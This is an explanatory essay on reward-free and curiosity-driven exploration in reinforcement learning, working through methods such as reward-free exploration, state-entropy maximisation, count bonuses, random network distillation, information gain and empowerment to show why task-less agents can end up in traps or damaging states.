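# Why Exploration Without an Objective Leads AI Agents into Dangerous States

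## What is exploration without an objective, and what counts as danger?

Objective-agnostic exploration is a way of training a learning agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by having it explore its surroundings without a task. The training signal doesn't indicate what is good, bad or wanted. For example, a walking robot might earn a point each time it reaches a new position. If it starts at the top of a staircase, every position on the way down is new, so it earns points whether it walks or falls.

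### The reinforcement learning loop

Exploration of this kind belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The usual vocabulary comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The agent is the part that learns and decides, and the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step the agent observes the current state, a complete description of its situation (a robot's joint positions, say, or a page of a website), and chooses an action. The environment then moves into a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the total reward goes up over time.

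Many problems break up into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. An episode ends in a terminal state, and a reset then returns the agent to a starting point. Resets are important to danger because a simulated robot that falls into a pit gets another episode, while a real one may not.

Sutton and Barto usually count a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment rather than the agent, because the learning program cannot completely control them. Under this definition, a broken leg is a change in the environment, and the agent has no built-in reason to treat it differently from any other change.

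In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward supplies that reason. One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3. Only that −3 makes a flat battery bad. Without the rewards, running flat and being rescued is just another way to get from low charge to high, like recharging at the base.

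An agent with no task still needs a signal to guide its behavior. Most methods give it an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience, for instance from how rarely it has visited a state. The agent learns from this reward in the same way it would learn from a task reward.

### Why researchers leave the task out

One reason to explore without an objective is that task rewards can be very rare. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that reinforcement learning works well when random sequences of actions easily find rewards, and tends to fail otherwise. Designers could add intermediate rewards, but doing so for every task is often impractical. The paper's main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes. An agent trained only on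 a novelty bonus, without the score, consistently found more than half of the game's rooms.

Even when a designer can write a reward, the first attempt is often wrong. Engineers typically write one, train the agent, dislike the resulting behaviour, and revise the reward. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) observe that collecting new experience for every revision is wasteful, and propose collecting it once. In their setting, the agent first explores without a reward and records the states it visits, the actions it takes and what follows. It then loses access to the environment and receives a reward, which an adversary may have designed. It must work out a near-optimal policy for that reward from the record alone, and the same record must work for any number of rewards.

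This formal setting is called reward-free exploration, and Jin and colleagues prove how many episodes it takes. Because the later reward could be anything, the agent cannot skip a region that looks unpromising. It must visit every state that some policy can reach with more than a negligible probability. This affects safety because those states can include dangerous ones, such as the foot of the stairs for a robot on a landing.

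Recent work tends to describe the same idea as pre-training. *SEMDICE* (2025) presents a method for learning a policy without task rewards so that the agent can adapt quickly to tasks nobody has yet specified. A more ambitious hope is that agents without fixed goals will find things their designers would not have thought to ask for. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) accepts that such systems can reach creative solutions, but argues that the same lack of guidance makes them hard to steer towards safe outcomes. If that is right, it may not be possible to remove the risk without giving up some of the benefit.

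The methods fall into two broad families. Coverage-driven methods reward the agent for spreading its visits as evenly as possible over the states it can reach. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes this aim as uniform long-run coverage. Curiosity-driven methods reward the agent for encountering things that are new to it or that it finds hard to predict.

Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish methods that reduce the agent's uncertainty from methods that maximise the space it covers. The two groups overlap, since an agent rewarded for novelty will also tend to spread out. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly groups methods by whether they reward novelty or prediction error. Amin and colleagues also include "blind" exploration,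 in which the agent acts at random without using any information. They warn that random choice can lead to repeated unsafe actions, especially on robots.

### Three senses of danger

Safe exploration researchers do not agree on what safety is. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list several definitions, including staying out of states that humans have labelled unsafe, keeping every mistake reversible, avoiding side effects, and acting in line with human preferences. For an agent exploring without a task, it helps to separate three meanings of "dangerous state": a state with a cost label, a trap, and a state that does damage.

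A cost label comes from outside the agent. Somebody writes a cost function, which scores each state or action by how harmful it is. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments in which the cost is separate from the task reward and is by default 1 at every step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Work on real robots also uses cost functions. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), a robot discovers varied movements without a task, but a user first supplies a cost function that marks out a hand-defined set of safe states, because some of the "skills" a robot can discover, such as falling, may break it.

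A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which the agent can no longer reach the rest of the environment. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift to bring them back up. An environment without traps is ergodic: the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually recover from any mistake. Most of the exploration algorithms of the time came with guarantees that assumed ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present this as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting problems, and that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. (A later theorem about agents that try everything turns on the same assumption.)

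Damage is harm to the agent, its surroundings or people, whether or not anyone has labelled it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) mentions robot helicopters that hit the ground or destroy property, and industrial control systems that cause serious trouble. Damage can also be nonphysical. Ray and colleagues include false answers to questions about medical emergencies and recommendations that expose people to psychologically harmful material.

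Damage also depends on the agent's hardware, since random movements that one robot survives could wreck a more delicate one. *SLAC* (2025) reports that a task-agnostic objective on its own gives a robot "no notion of safety" and can lead to irreversible damage on real hardware. It adds penalties for large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot that can survive flailing at random because its motors are large for its size and its joints cannot make it collide with itself.

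Often all three senses apply at once. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small test world in which a robot that is not waterproof crosses an island. Water breaks the robot and ends the episode, and the robot receives a reading of its distance from the nearest water, which serves as a label. But the senses can also come apart:

- **A label without a trap or damage.** The "hazards" in Safety Gym are circles on the floor with no physical substance. A robot that enters one incurs a cost, but it breaks nothing and can drive straight out again.
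- **A trap without damage or a visible label.** In another world from Leike and colleagues, the robot can reach its goal by a short path that pushes a box into a corner. The box is intact and the robot can carry on, but no sequence of moves will ever get the box out. The designers subtract points for this in a separate score that the robot never sees.
- **Damage without a label or a trap.** One of the easier Safety Gym tasks includes a vase, which stands for a fragile object, and the robot pays nothing for hitting it. It can knock into the vase and still go wherever it likes.

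Whether smashing a real vase counts as irreversible depends on what the description of a state includes. If it includes the vase's condition, the agent can never return to a state with an unbroken vase. But if it includes only the robot's position, the breakage isn't recorded, and an agent that checks whether it can get back to where it started will find nothing wrong.

None of the three senses alone defines danger satisfactorily. Labels cover only the dangers their writers foresaw. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that hard-coded rules work well when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid. Reversibility needs no such list, but Ray and colleagues object that it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Damage is presumably what people ultimately care about, but an agent with no labels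 and no task cannot identify it by observing the world.

Danger may be a property of an agent's policy rather than of the states it visits. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which two policies start with the same action and pass through the same intermediate state. One policy keeps a way home open with probability 0.8, while the other always ends in a dead end. The shared state is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, because the risk depends on what the agent does there and how often it comes back. "Dangerous state" is a convenient shorthand that does little harm when describing stairs or lava, but it is not accurate in general.

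### Indifference and attraction

An explorer can be indifferent to danger or attracted to it. An indifferent explorer's reward does not depend on danger, so a harmful state earns the same as an equally new harmless one. Such an explorer should run into danger roughly as often as dangerous states lie in its path. An attracted explorer's reward is systematically higher in dangerous states, or in the states around them, than in safe ones, so it could come to harm often even where dangerous states are rare.

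Researchers commonly say that an agent "seeks" such states. Burda and colleagues, for example, write that an agent rewarded for prediction errors will "seek out" random events, like coin tosses or television static. This means that the reward is high in those states, so training will push the policy toward them. It doesn't imply that the agent intends anything or recognizes that a state is harmful.

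Many standard exploration methods do nothing to avoid danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives two examples, epsilon-greedy, which picks a random action some fraction of the time, and R-max, which treats actions it knows little about as though they were very rewarding. The danger may grow as exploration gets better. The same paper suggests that methods that follow a coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than random ones. A robot that moves at random may never get across the landing, whereas one that plans its way to unvisited positions will reach the stairs quite reliably.

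*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared simple agents with different rewards in the same grid world, which contained walls, lava that kills the agent, and ice on which it slips unpredictably. A reward for novelty depended only on how often the agent had visited a cell, so an unvisited lava cell was worth as much as an unvisited patch of floor. By contrast, a reward for information gain, given for observations that change the agent's beliefs about how its environment works, attracted the agent to danger. It produced the most thorough exploration of the grid, but it also drew the agent back to the ice, whose effects it could never fully predict, and from there the agent often slid into the lava. A third reward, for empowerment, measured how much the agent's actions influenced what happened next. The agent with this reward never died because it stayed where it started.

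These were small simulations, with 10,000 steps and five runs for each reward. The information-gain reward favoured the ice, and the lava was dangerous to that agent because the designers had put it close to the ice. How far the finding carries over to other environments therefore depends on how often unpredictable things are also harmful.

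## How do coverage-driven methods decide where to go?

Coverage-driven methods steer the agent towards the states it has visited least, allowing for how hard each is to reach. They don't account for how harmful a state is. For one of these methods, the reward-free exploration of Jin and colleagues, we can use a theorem to estimate how often the agent will enter a hazard.

### A policy for every destination

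Jin and colleagues assume an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. After exploring, the agent receives a reward function that gives between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total reward for an episode is at most H. The agent succeeds if, for any such reward function, it can find a policy whose average total reward is within a small amount, ε, of the best possible.

Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect enough data about them. The method therefore guarantees good coverage only of "significant" states. A state is significant at a given step if at least one policy reaches it at that step with probability δ or more, where δ is a small cut-off. The paper's example has five states. The agent starts in s0 and picks one of two actions, which takes it to another state, where it stays for the rest of the episode. No action leads to s4, and the best policy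 for reaching s2 gets there one time in a million. If δ is one in 100,000, then s2 and s4 are insignificant, while s1 and s3 are significant.

The exploration algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a state and a step, and invent a reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that step and nothing otherwise.
2. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward for a fixed number of episodes, and keep the policies it used. The best policy for such a reward is the one most likely to reach the target.
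3. Change these policies so that, at the target, they choose among all the actions with equal probability.
4. Repeat this for every state and every step, and pool the policies.
5. Collect the data by drawing a policy at random from the pool for each new episode.

The agent then counts outcomes to estimate where each action leads from each state. Once a reward is specified, a standard planning method can use these estimates to find a policy.

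With 100 states and 20 steps, the algorithm has 2,000 targets, which include every reachable hazard. If one of a robot's states is the foot of the stairs, the algorithm trains the robot to be there at step 1, then at step 2, and so on, as reliably as it can. It does the same for each patch of carpet, so it still doesn't favour the hazard, but the robot has now practised getting to the foot of the stairs.

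The algorithm has to explore the stairs, because the later reward might be given only for being at the foot of them. Most users would presumably prefer a robot that keeps off the stairs. Such a robot needs to know which movements take it over the edge, but not what it can do at the bottom. The algorithm needs the extra visits to be ready for any reward. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes reward-free exploration as covering the environment up front, which multiplies the number of episodes by a further factor of S.

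### How often the agent enters a hazard

The guarantee is that, for any significant state at a given step and any action there, no policy is more than 2SAH times as likely to reach that state and take that action as a policy drawn from the pool. The 2 appears because the learned policies for a target are, on average, at least half as likely to reach it as the best policy. The SH appears because the pool mixes policies for SH different targets, and the A because the agent chooses evenly among A actions at the target.

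Suppose there are 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, so that 2SAH is 16,000, and some policy can reach a hazard at a particular step with probability 0.5. The pool must then reach the hazard and take any given action there with probability at least 0.5/16,000, or 1 in 32,000. Over a million episodes of data collection, the agent takes each of the four actions in the hazard at least about 31 times, so it enters the hazard at least about 125 times. Counting directly gives the same answer, because about 500 of the episodes use a policy aimed at this hazard at this step, and at least a quarter of those reach it.

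These figures are minimum averages. The theorem covers one step at a time, so they exclude visits at the other 19 steps and visits by policies on their way somewhere else. They also exclude the episodes in which the agent learned its policies. While learning to reach this hazard, the agent gets there on average in at least a quarter of its attempts. A million episodes is only a round number, but the leading term of the paper's formula, before a constant and a logarithmic factor, gives about 128 billion episodes for the agent to come within 1 point of the best possible total, where the maximum is 20.

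A rate of 125 in a million episodes would hardly matter in a simulator, but on a real robot, the first entry could end the experiment.

### Can the agent leave dangerous states out?

The theorem allows the agent to ignore some states, and whether the worst dangers are among them depends on how Jin and colleagues set the cut-off δ, the probability of reaching a state below which the agent may ignore it. If the agent ignores a state, its plans may be wrong about what happens there, but it can lose at most H, the value of a whole episode. This could happen in any of S states at any of H steps, each with probability below δ, so the total loss is at most SH²δ. Setting δ to ε/(2SH²) keeps this loss below half of ε. In the running example, with ε equal to 1, the cut-off is 1 in 80,000.

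So the agent may skip a state only if a policy designed to get there would succeed less than once in 80,000 episodes. This cut-off depends on how difficult the state is to reach, not how much harm it does. A robot that starts next to a staircase must still learn to reach it, even though it may skip a harmless state that is very improbable. And because the algorithm cannot identify in advance which states fall below the cut-off, it spends as many learning episodes trying to reach each of them as it spends on any other state.

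The calculation also assumes that no loss can exceed H, so wrecking a robot is treated as no worse than wasting an episode. To allow for losses a thousand times larger with the same accuracy, designers would have to make δ a thousand times smaller. More of the improbable states would then become significant, and the agent would have to explore more hazards to meet the guarantee.

A better approach may be to let the agent learn about several states at once. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes each combination of state and action by a list of features, and assumes that both the reward and the agent's movements depend linearly on them. The exploration reward is higher where the agent is more uncertain, which is where the features are unlike those it has already met. The number of episodes the agent needs then depends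 on the number of features and the length of an episode, not on the number of states. In principle, such an agent could learn what a hazard does without entering it, if the hazard's features are a combination of features it has seen in safe places. A hazard with unfamiliar features would still have a high exploration reward. The linearity assumption is also strong. Wang and colleagues prove that if only the value of the best policy is linear in the features, the agent may need exponentially many episodes.

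For the original setting, in which the agent learns about each state separately, the newest results make exploration more efficient but still require coverage. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) replaces the separate learning runs for each target with a single run. The agent receives a reward of 1/(c + n) for each action, where n is the number of times it has already taken that action in that state at that step, and c is a constant. No policy now aims specifically at the hazard, but visiting the hazard yields a larger reward than visiting a familiar stretch of floor until the agent has visited it about as often.

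If we ignore constants and logarithms, this reduces the number of episodes in the running example's learning stage by a factor of 80 million compared with Jin and colleagues' method. The largest term in the number of data-collection episodes is 400 times smaller, although earlier researchers had already achieved that rate in 2021. Ridel and Cohen prove that any reward-free method needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes in the worst case, so the rate cannot fall further. Fewer episodes should mean fewer entries into the hazard overall.

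However, the share of episodes that enter the hazard does not necessarily fall. Ridel and Cohen's theorem still provides "near-uniform coverage" of the significant states and actions, and it limits how often any policy could reach the rest. The ideal policy that their algorithm approximates has a ratio of at most SAH, half of Jin and colleagues' figure. In the running example, this would double the minimum number of entries to about 250 in a million episodes. The algorithm matches the ideal policy only up to constant and logarithmic factors, so its minimum could be lower.

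Ridel and Cohen also consider an agent whose later reward will come from a limited list. This restriction reduces the main part of the data requirement by a further factor of S, which is a hundredfold in the example. But the agent still builds its exploration policy as before, without using the list to decide which states it can avoid, so it would go to the stairs even if every reward on the list penalised them.

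### Spreading time evenly

A separate target for every state is impractical for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously. Many methods instead give the agent's policy a single score for evenness, its state entropy. If d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, then

state entropy = −Σ d(s) ln d(s),

where the sum runs over all states. The score is zero when the agent spends all its time in one state, and it reaches its maximum, ln S, when every state gets an equal share.

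In a room with ten states, one of them hazardous, an agent that can move freely between any two states would get the highest score, ln 10 (about 2.30), by spending 10% of its time in each state, including the hazard. If it avoided the hazard and divided its time equally among the other nine states, it would score ln 9 (about 2.20), which is less than 5% lower. A designer could therefore make the agent avoid the hazard with little loss of score. But training only pushes the score up, and the score keeps rising until the agent spends a full 10% of its time in the hazard. The incentive is also strongest at the beginning, with the first 1% of time in the hazard producing almost a third of the total gain.

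A coverage-driven method can aim to cover some places more than others. In *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026) give every combination of state and action a weight, and set the incentive to visit it at (weight/share of time)^ρ, where a higher ρ favours neglected combinations more strongly. If two combinations have equal weight but one has had a tenth of the visits, its incentive is ten times as large when ρ is 1 and a hundred times as large when ρ is 2. As ρ grows, the method concentrates on the combinations the agent has visited least relative to their weight.

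In the ten-state room, giving the hazard a hundredth of the weight of the other states would reduce its share to about 0.1%. But every weight must be above zero, so the agent can never rule a state out. Somebody also has to know which state is the hazard before lowering its weight, as with maximising entropy under a safety limit.

When states are continuous, the agent almost never visits exactly the same one twice, so it cannot count visits. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, look at the gaps between visits instead. Their method, MEPOL, takes N visited states and draws a ball around each one, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour. If Vᵢ is the volume of the ball around state i, then k/(N·Vᵢ) estimates how densely the visits cluster there. The estimate of the entropy is

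−(1/N) Σ ln(k/(N·Vᵢ)) + a correction that depends only on k.

Large balls mean that the visits are far apart, which raises the estimate.

MEPOL runs the current policy to collect a batch of states, then adjusts the policy to raise the estimate. It can make several adjustments with one batch by giving more weight to the states the changed policy would be more likely to reach. Once the new policy has moved too far from the one that collected the data, MEPOL collects a fresh batch.

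Mutti and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies, and other researchers have since tried maximum-entropy exploration on quadruped robots. With no task, a simulated four-legged "Ant" learned to jump and rotate, and a humanoid learned to crawl and stand up. The Ant's score counted only its position and the orientation of its torso. Turning over can raise that score because being upside down is far from being upright on this measure. When the experimenters later started the Ant on its back and rewarded it for getting upright, the MEPOL policy could do so without further training. A robot that has explored falling over may therefore be better at recovering, as long as the falls don't damage it.

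The 10% in the ten-state room is an ideal that practical methods only approach. *SEMDICE* compared several of them on a simulated car that has to build momentum to escape a valley. Three methods designed to maximise entropy, including MEPOL, failed to settle on a single policy. Their coverage kept shifting during training, so the time they spend in a hazard could also rise and fall.

Visits can also be even across many runs without being even within any one of them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a three-state environment in which every entropy-maximising policy picks a state at random and stays there. In the ten-state room, such a policy would spend one run in ten entirely in the hazard. For a hazard that does damage through long exposure, such as heat, this would be much worse than many brief visits.

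In *ELEMENT*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found a related difference with a simulated Ant on open ground. When they rewarded it for visiting states evenly within each episode, it tended to keep going in one direction, which took it through the most new states. When they rewarded it for visiting states evenly over its whole lifetime, it turned away from directions it had already explored. An agent with the lifetime reward should therefore lose interest in a hazard after enough visits, while an agent with the per-episode reward has the same reason to enter it in every episode.

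In their theory for MEPOL, Mutti and colleagues assume that the environment is ergodic under every policy, which they say allows them to exclude "unsafe behaviors or dangerous states". Gu and colleagues make a similar assumption. Without this assumption, visiting all states evenly can be fatal. Suppose the hazard in the ten-state room is a trap, and each episode lasts ten steps. An agent can then get a perfect score by visiting the nine safe states first and stepping into the trap at the end of every episode.

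## How do curiosity-driven methods decide what is worth seeing?

Curiosity-driven methods score each experience as it happens, and the agent learns to go where the scores are high. None of these scores measures harm, but they depend on rarity, unpredictability, difficulty or loss of control, which often accompany it. How an agent treats a hazard therefore depends on which of these affect its score.

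### Counting visits

The simplest reward depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited a state. Burda and colleagues note that earlier work used both 1/n and 1/√n. With 1/√n, the first visit earns a reward of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

The bonus uses a square root because when an agent estimates an action's effect by averaging n results, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The bonus therefore reflects how wrong the estimate could still be. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a well-known version that Strehl and Littman published in 2008, in which the agent counts how many times it has tried each action in each state and adds β/√n to the task reward, where β is a constant. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds a new algorithm on this formula.

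Counting becomes impractical when states have many dimensions. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walker whose states and actions together have 26 dimensions. Even if each dimension had only ten possible values, the table of counts would need 10²⁶ entries.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count of visits to each state with a "pseudo-count". A statistical model estimates how probable each state is, and the pseudo-count depends on how much one more sighting raises that probability. If the probability rises from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1, but if it rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. Similar states share their counts, so a state can have a positive pseudo-count before the agent has visited it.

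Count-based bonuses depend only on how rarely a state has been visited, so the bonus for a hazardous state fades as quickly as the bonus for a safe one. Pseudo-counts can also make a hazard hard to distinguish from its surroundings, since a wet patch of floor that looks almost like familiar dry floor would have nearly the same low bonus.

### Predicting what comes next

Another approach trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the size of the model's error as the agent's reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues adapted it to images in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), and researchers still use their version as a standard comparison.

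Predicting every pixel of an image is difficult and often pointless. Pathak and colleagues imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict where each leaf will be, so its reward never fades. They instead have the agent predict a short list of numbers, called features, that a neural network extracts from the image. They train this network to work out which action the agent took from the features before and after it. The leaves don't help with that, so the network has no incentive to represent them. The reward is

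(η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

where η sets the scale. If η is 1, the prediction is (0.2, 0.7) and the actual features are (0.5, 0.3), the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the agent earns 0.125.

This reward is higher when outcomes are harder to predict. A robot that has only walked on flat floors will predict badly when it steps off a stair landing, so its first fall earns a large reward. If it keeps falling in the same way, the model learns to predict the fall and the reward shrinks, although each fall may do as much damage as the first.

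The choice of features can also create a blind spot. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include things that can affect the agent even if it can't control them, such as a vehicle with another driver. But the network only learns features that help it identify the agent's own actions. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that such features may leave out important things the agent can't immediately affect. An approaching vehicle might then make little difference to the reward until it hits the agent.

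### The noisy TV

Prediction error is a poor guide to what is worth seeing when the environment is random. Suppose a television switches to one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. The best possible model gives each channel a probability of 1/8. If the reward is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the channel that appeared, every press earns 3 bits, however many times the agent has pressed the button, while a corridor that the model predicts perfectly earns nothing. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem.

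In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues built such a television into a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent was rewarded both for reaching a goal and for prediction errors. The television drastically slowed learning, although agents trained for long enough sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. Pathak and colleagues' features did not solve the problem. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, explain that these features filter out randomness unrelated to the agent's actions, but not randomness that its actions trigger.

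The problem arises because prediction error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience, so the agent can reduce it by gathering more, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, which more experience won't reduce. Burda and colleagues add that errors can also persist because the model is too simple, lacks necessary information or trains badly. A hazard can therefore act like a noisy TV without being truly random. If some steps on a staircase are loose and the robot's camera can't show which, the model will keep failing to predict which ones will move.

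### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids predicting the future at all. The designers create a neural network with random weights and never train it. For any observation, it outputs an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. They then train a second network, the predictor, to produce the same output on the observations the agent collects. The reward is

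‖predictor's output − random network's output‖².

If the random network outputs (1, 3) and the predictor outputs (0, 1), the reward is 1 + 4 = 5. After training on similar observations, the predictor might output (0.9, 2.8), and the reward would fall to 0.05. Burda and colleagues tested the idea by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples it had of that digit, the smaller its error on new images of it. The error can therefore serve as a rough visit count when observations are too complicated to count directly.

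A coin toss can't produce a lasting reward under this method, because it has only two results and the predictor soon learns both. Television static can keep producing reward, because a screen of just 200 black or white pixels has about 10⁶⁰ possible patterns, and almost every one the agent sees will be new.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this in a 30 by 30 grid whose cells each displayed a pattern of 200 binary pixels. In the learnable half of the grid, each cell kept the same pattern. In the other half, each cell showed a new random pattern on every visit. The best guess for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the error for a whole random pattern can't fall below about √200 × 0.5, or 7.07. After each agent had trained a model of the patterns for 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's error on the learnable half.

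| What the agent's reward was based on | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, using the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Fall in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, using the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise | 1.86 |

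The prediction-error agent stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps. Its final error there was about what it would get by guessing 0.5 for every pixel, so its model had learned almost nothing about that half. Random network distillation failed almost as badly when its input was the pattern, but did slightly better than random movement when its input was the agent's position. So this method's vulnerability to noise depends on which input its designers choose.

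The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain, because the bonus for a cell should fade whether or not its pattern is random, much as it does for random network distillation on positions. The most successful method was Bhaskara and Wang's own, which trains another model to estimate how much error will remain no matter how much the agent learns, and subtracts that estimate. Random movement does well in this test because the grid has no obstacles, so it may not do as well in a building with doors and stairs.

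Random network distillation responds to how unfamiliar a state looks, whether or not it is dangerous. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) found in *Self-supervised network distillation* that the method responds to large changes in what the agent sees but barely responds to small ones. A hairline crack in a step might barely affect the reward, whereas a harmless flashing screen could raise it a great deal. They also found that the signal fades as the predictor improves, even for states that the agent has not explored well.

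The method remains popular. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes it as "already a strong exploration method". *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies it to the internal activity of language models learning to solve math problems, and *Count Counts* (2025) uses a count-based bonus for similar training. Because these models also have a task reward, designers can limit the curiosity bonus relative to it, which they can't do for an agent with no task. *CDE* (2025), for example, caps its bonus for surprising answers at a fixed fraction of the task reward, because the model might otherwise produce answers that are surprising but poor.

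### Measuring what the agent learns

Information gain rewards a change in the agent's beliefs, not an error. The agent gives a probability to each possible model of its environment and updates these probabilities after every observation. In Houthooft and colleagues' version, the reward is

KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same.

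Suppose a robot is rewarded for information gain and assigns equal probability to a lever always opening a door and never opening it. The first pull shows which is true, so the reward is 1 bit, and further pulls add nothing. For a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start, the reward averages 0.28 bits for the first toss and about 0.007 for the hundredth. In principle, then, the information-gain reward from random outcomes soon becomes small. A reward for prediction error would stay at about 1 bit per toss for a fair coin.

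In practice, agents have to approximate their beliefs, and their behavior depends heavily on how well they do it. In the grid world of Mantiuk and colleagues, the information-gain agent kept returning to the slippery ice. A simplified version of their calculation suggests why. The agent predicts outcomes from how often it has seen them, so after one step on solid floor it is nearly certain what the next will do and learns almost nothing from taking it. Suppose a step on the ice leads to either of two cells at random, and the agent has slipped into each ten times. The next slip would still give it about 0.0016 bits of information. That is tiny, but the agent only compares rewards with one another, and once it knows the floor, the ice is the best source of information left.

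Houthooft and colleagues' approximation may have a similar weakness. They use a neural network in which each weight has a range of plausible values, and measure how far these ranges move after an observation. They then divide the result by the typical size of recent gains, so that experiences are scored relative to each other rather than by the absolute amount learned. As the agent runs out of things to learn, this division could make small remaining gains look large.

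A common shortcut is to train several models on the same experience and reward the agent where they disagree. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance of their predictions is 0.06. If the outcome is a fair coin toss, scored as 0 or 1, all three will eventually predict 0.5 and the reward will disappear. Joseph and colleagues tested this with noisy TVs in three grid-world puzzles. Agents rewarded for prediction error, random network distillation or state entropy almost never solved the puzzles. Only two methods, both based on disagreement, kept succeeding.

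Results outside the grid worlds were less clear. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the television also reduced the coverage of the simpler disagreement method. In a puzzle with buttons, random network distillation kept most of its coverage despite the television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes rewarding improvement in the agent's model, still calls robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem.

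A hazard affects information gain only while the agent has yet to learn the hazard's effects. Once a robot can predict exactly what happens when it steps off the landing, the drop earns the same bonus as familiar carpet. Researchers are still developing information-gain methods. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, calculates the bonus without training a neural network to do it.

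### Measuring control

Empowerment is the one measure here that falls when the agent loses control. It asks how much the agent could influence its future by choosing different actions, whatever it actually goes on to do. The formula is

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one tells you about the other. The maximum is over every way the agent could choose its actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that when actions have certain outcomes, this is just the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

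Their example is a maze in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. On open floor, one step can leave it in any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three squares, which gives 1.58 bits. If it is stuck, it can reach only one state and its empowerment is zero, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death. Empowerment is also zero on ice so slippery that the agent's choice of action does not affect where it ends up.

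Empowerment can be a weak warning of a trap until the agent is inside it. In two steps on open floor, the agent can reach 13 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Now suppose the square to the north is a pit it can never leave. The agent can still reach the pit, so it loses only the square beyond it. Its empowerment next to the pit is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, only 3% lower. If the agent looks just one step ahead, as Mantiuk and colleagues' simpler agent did, the pit doesn't lower its empowerment there.

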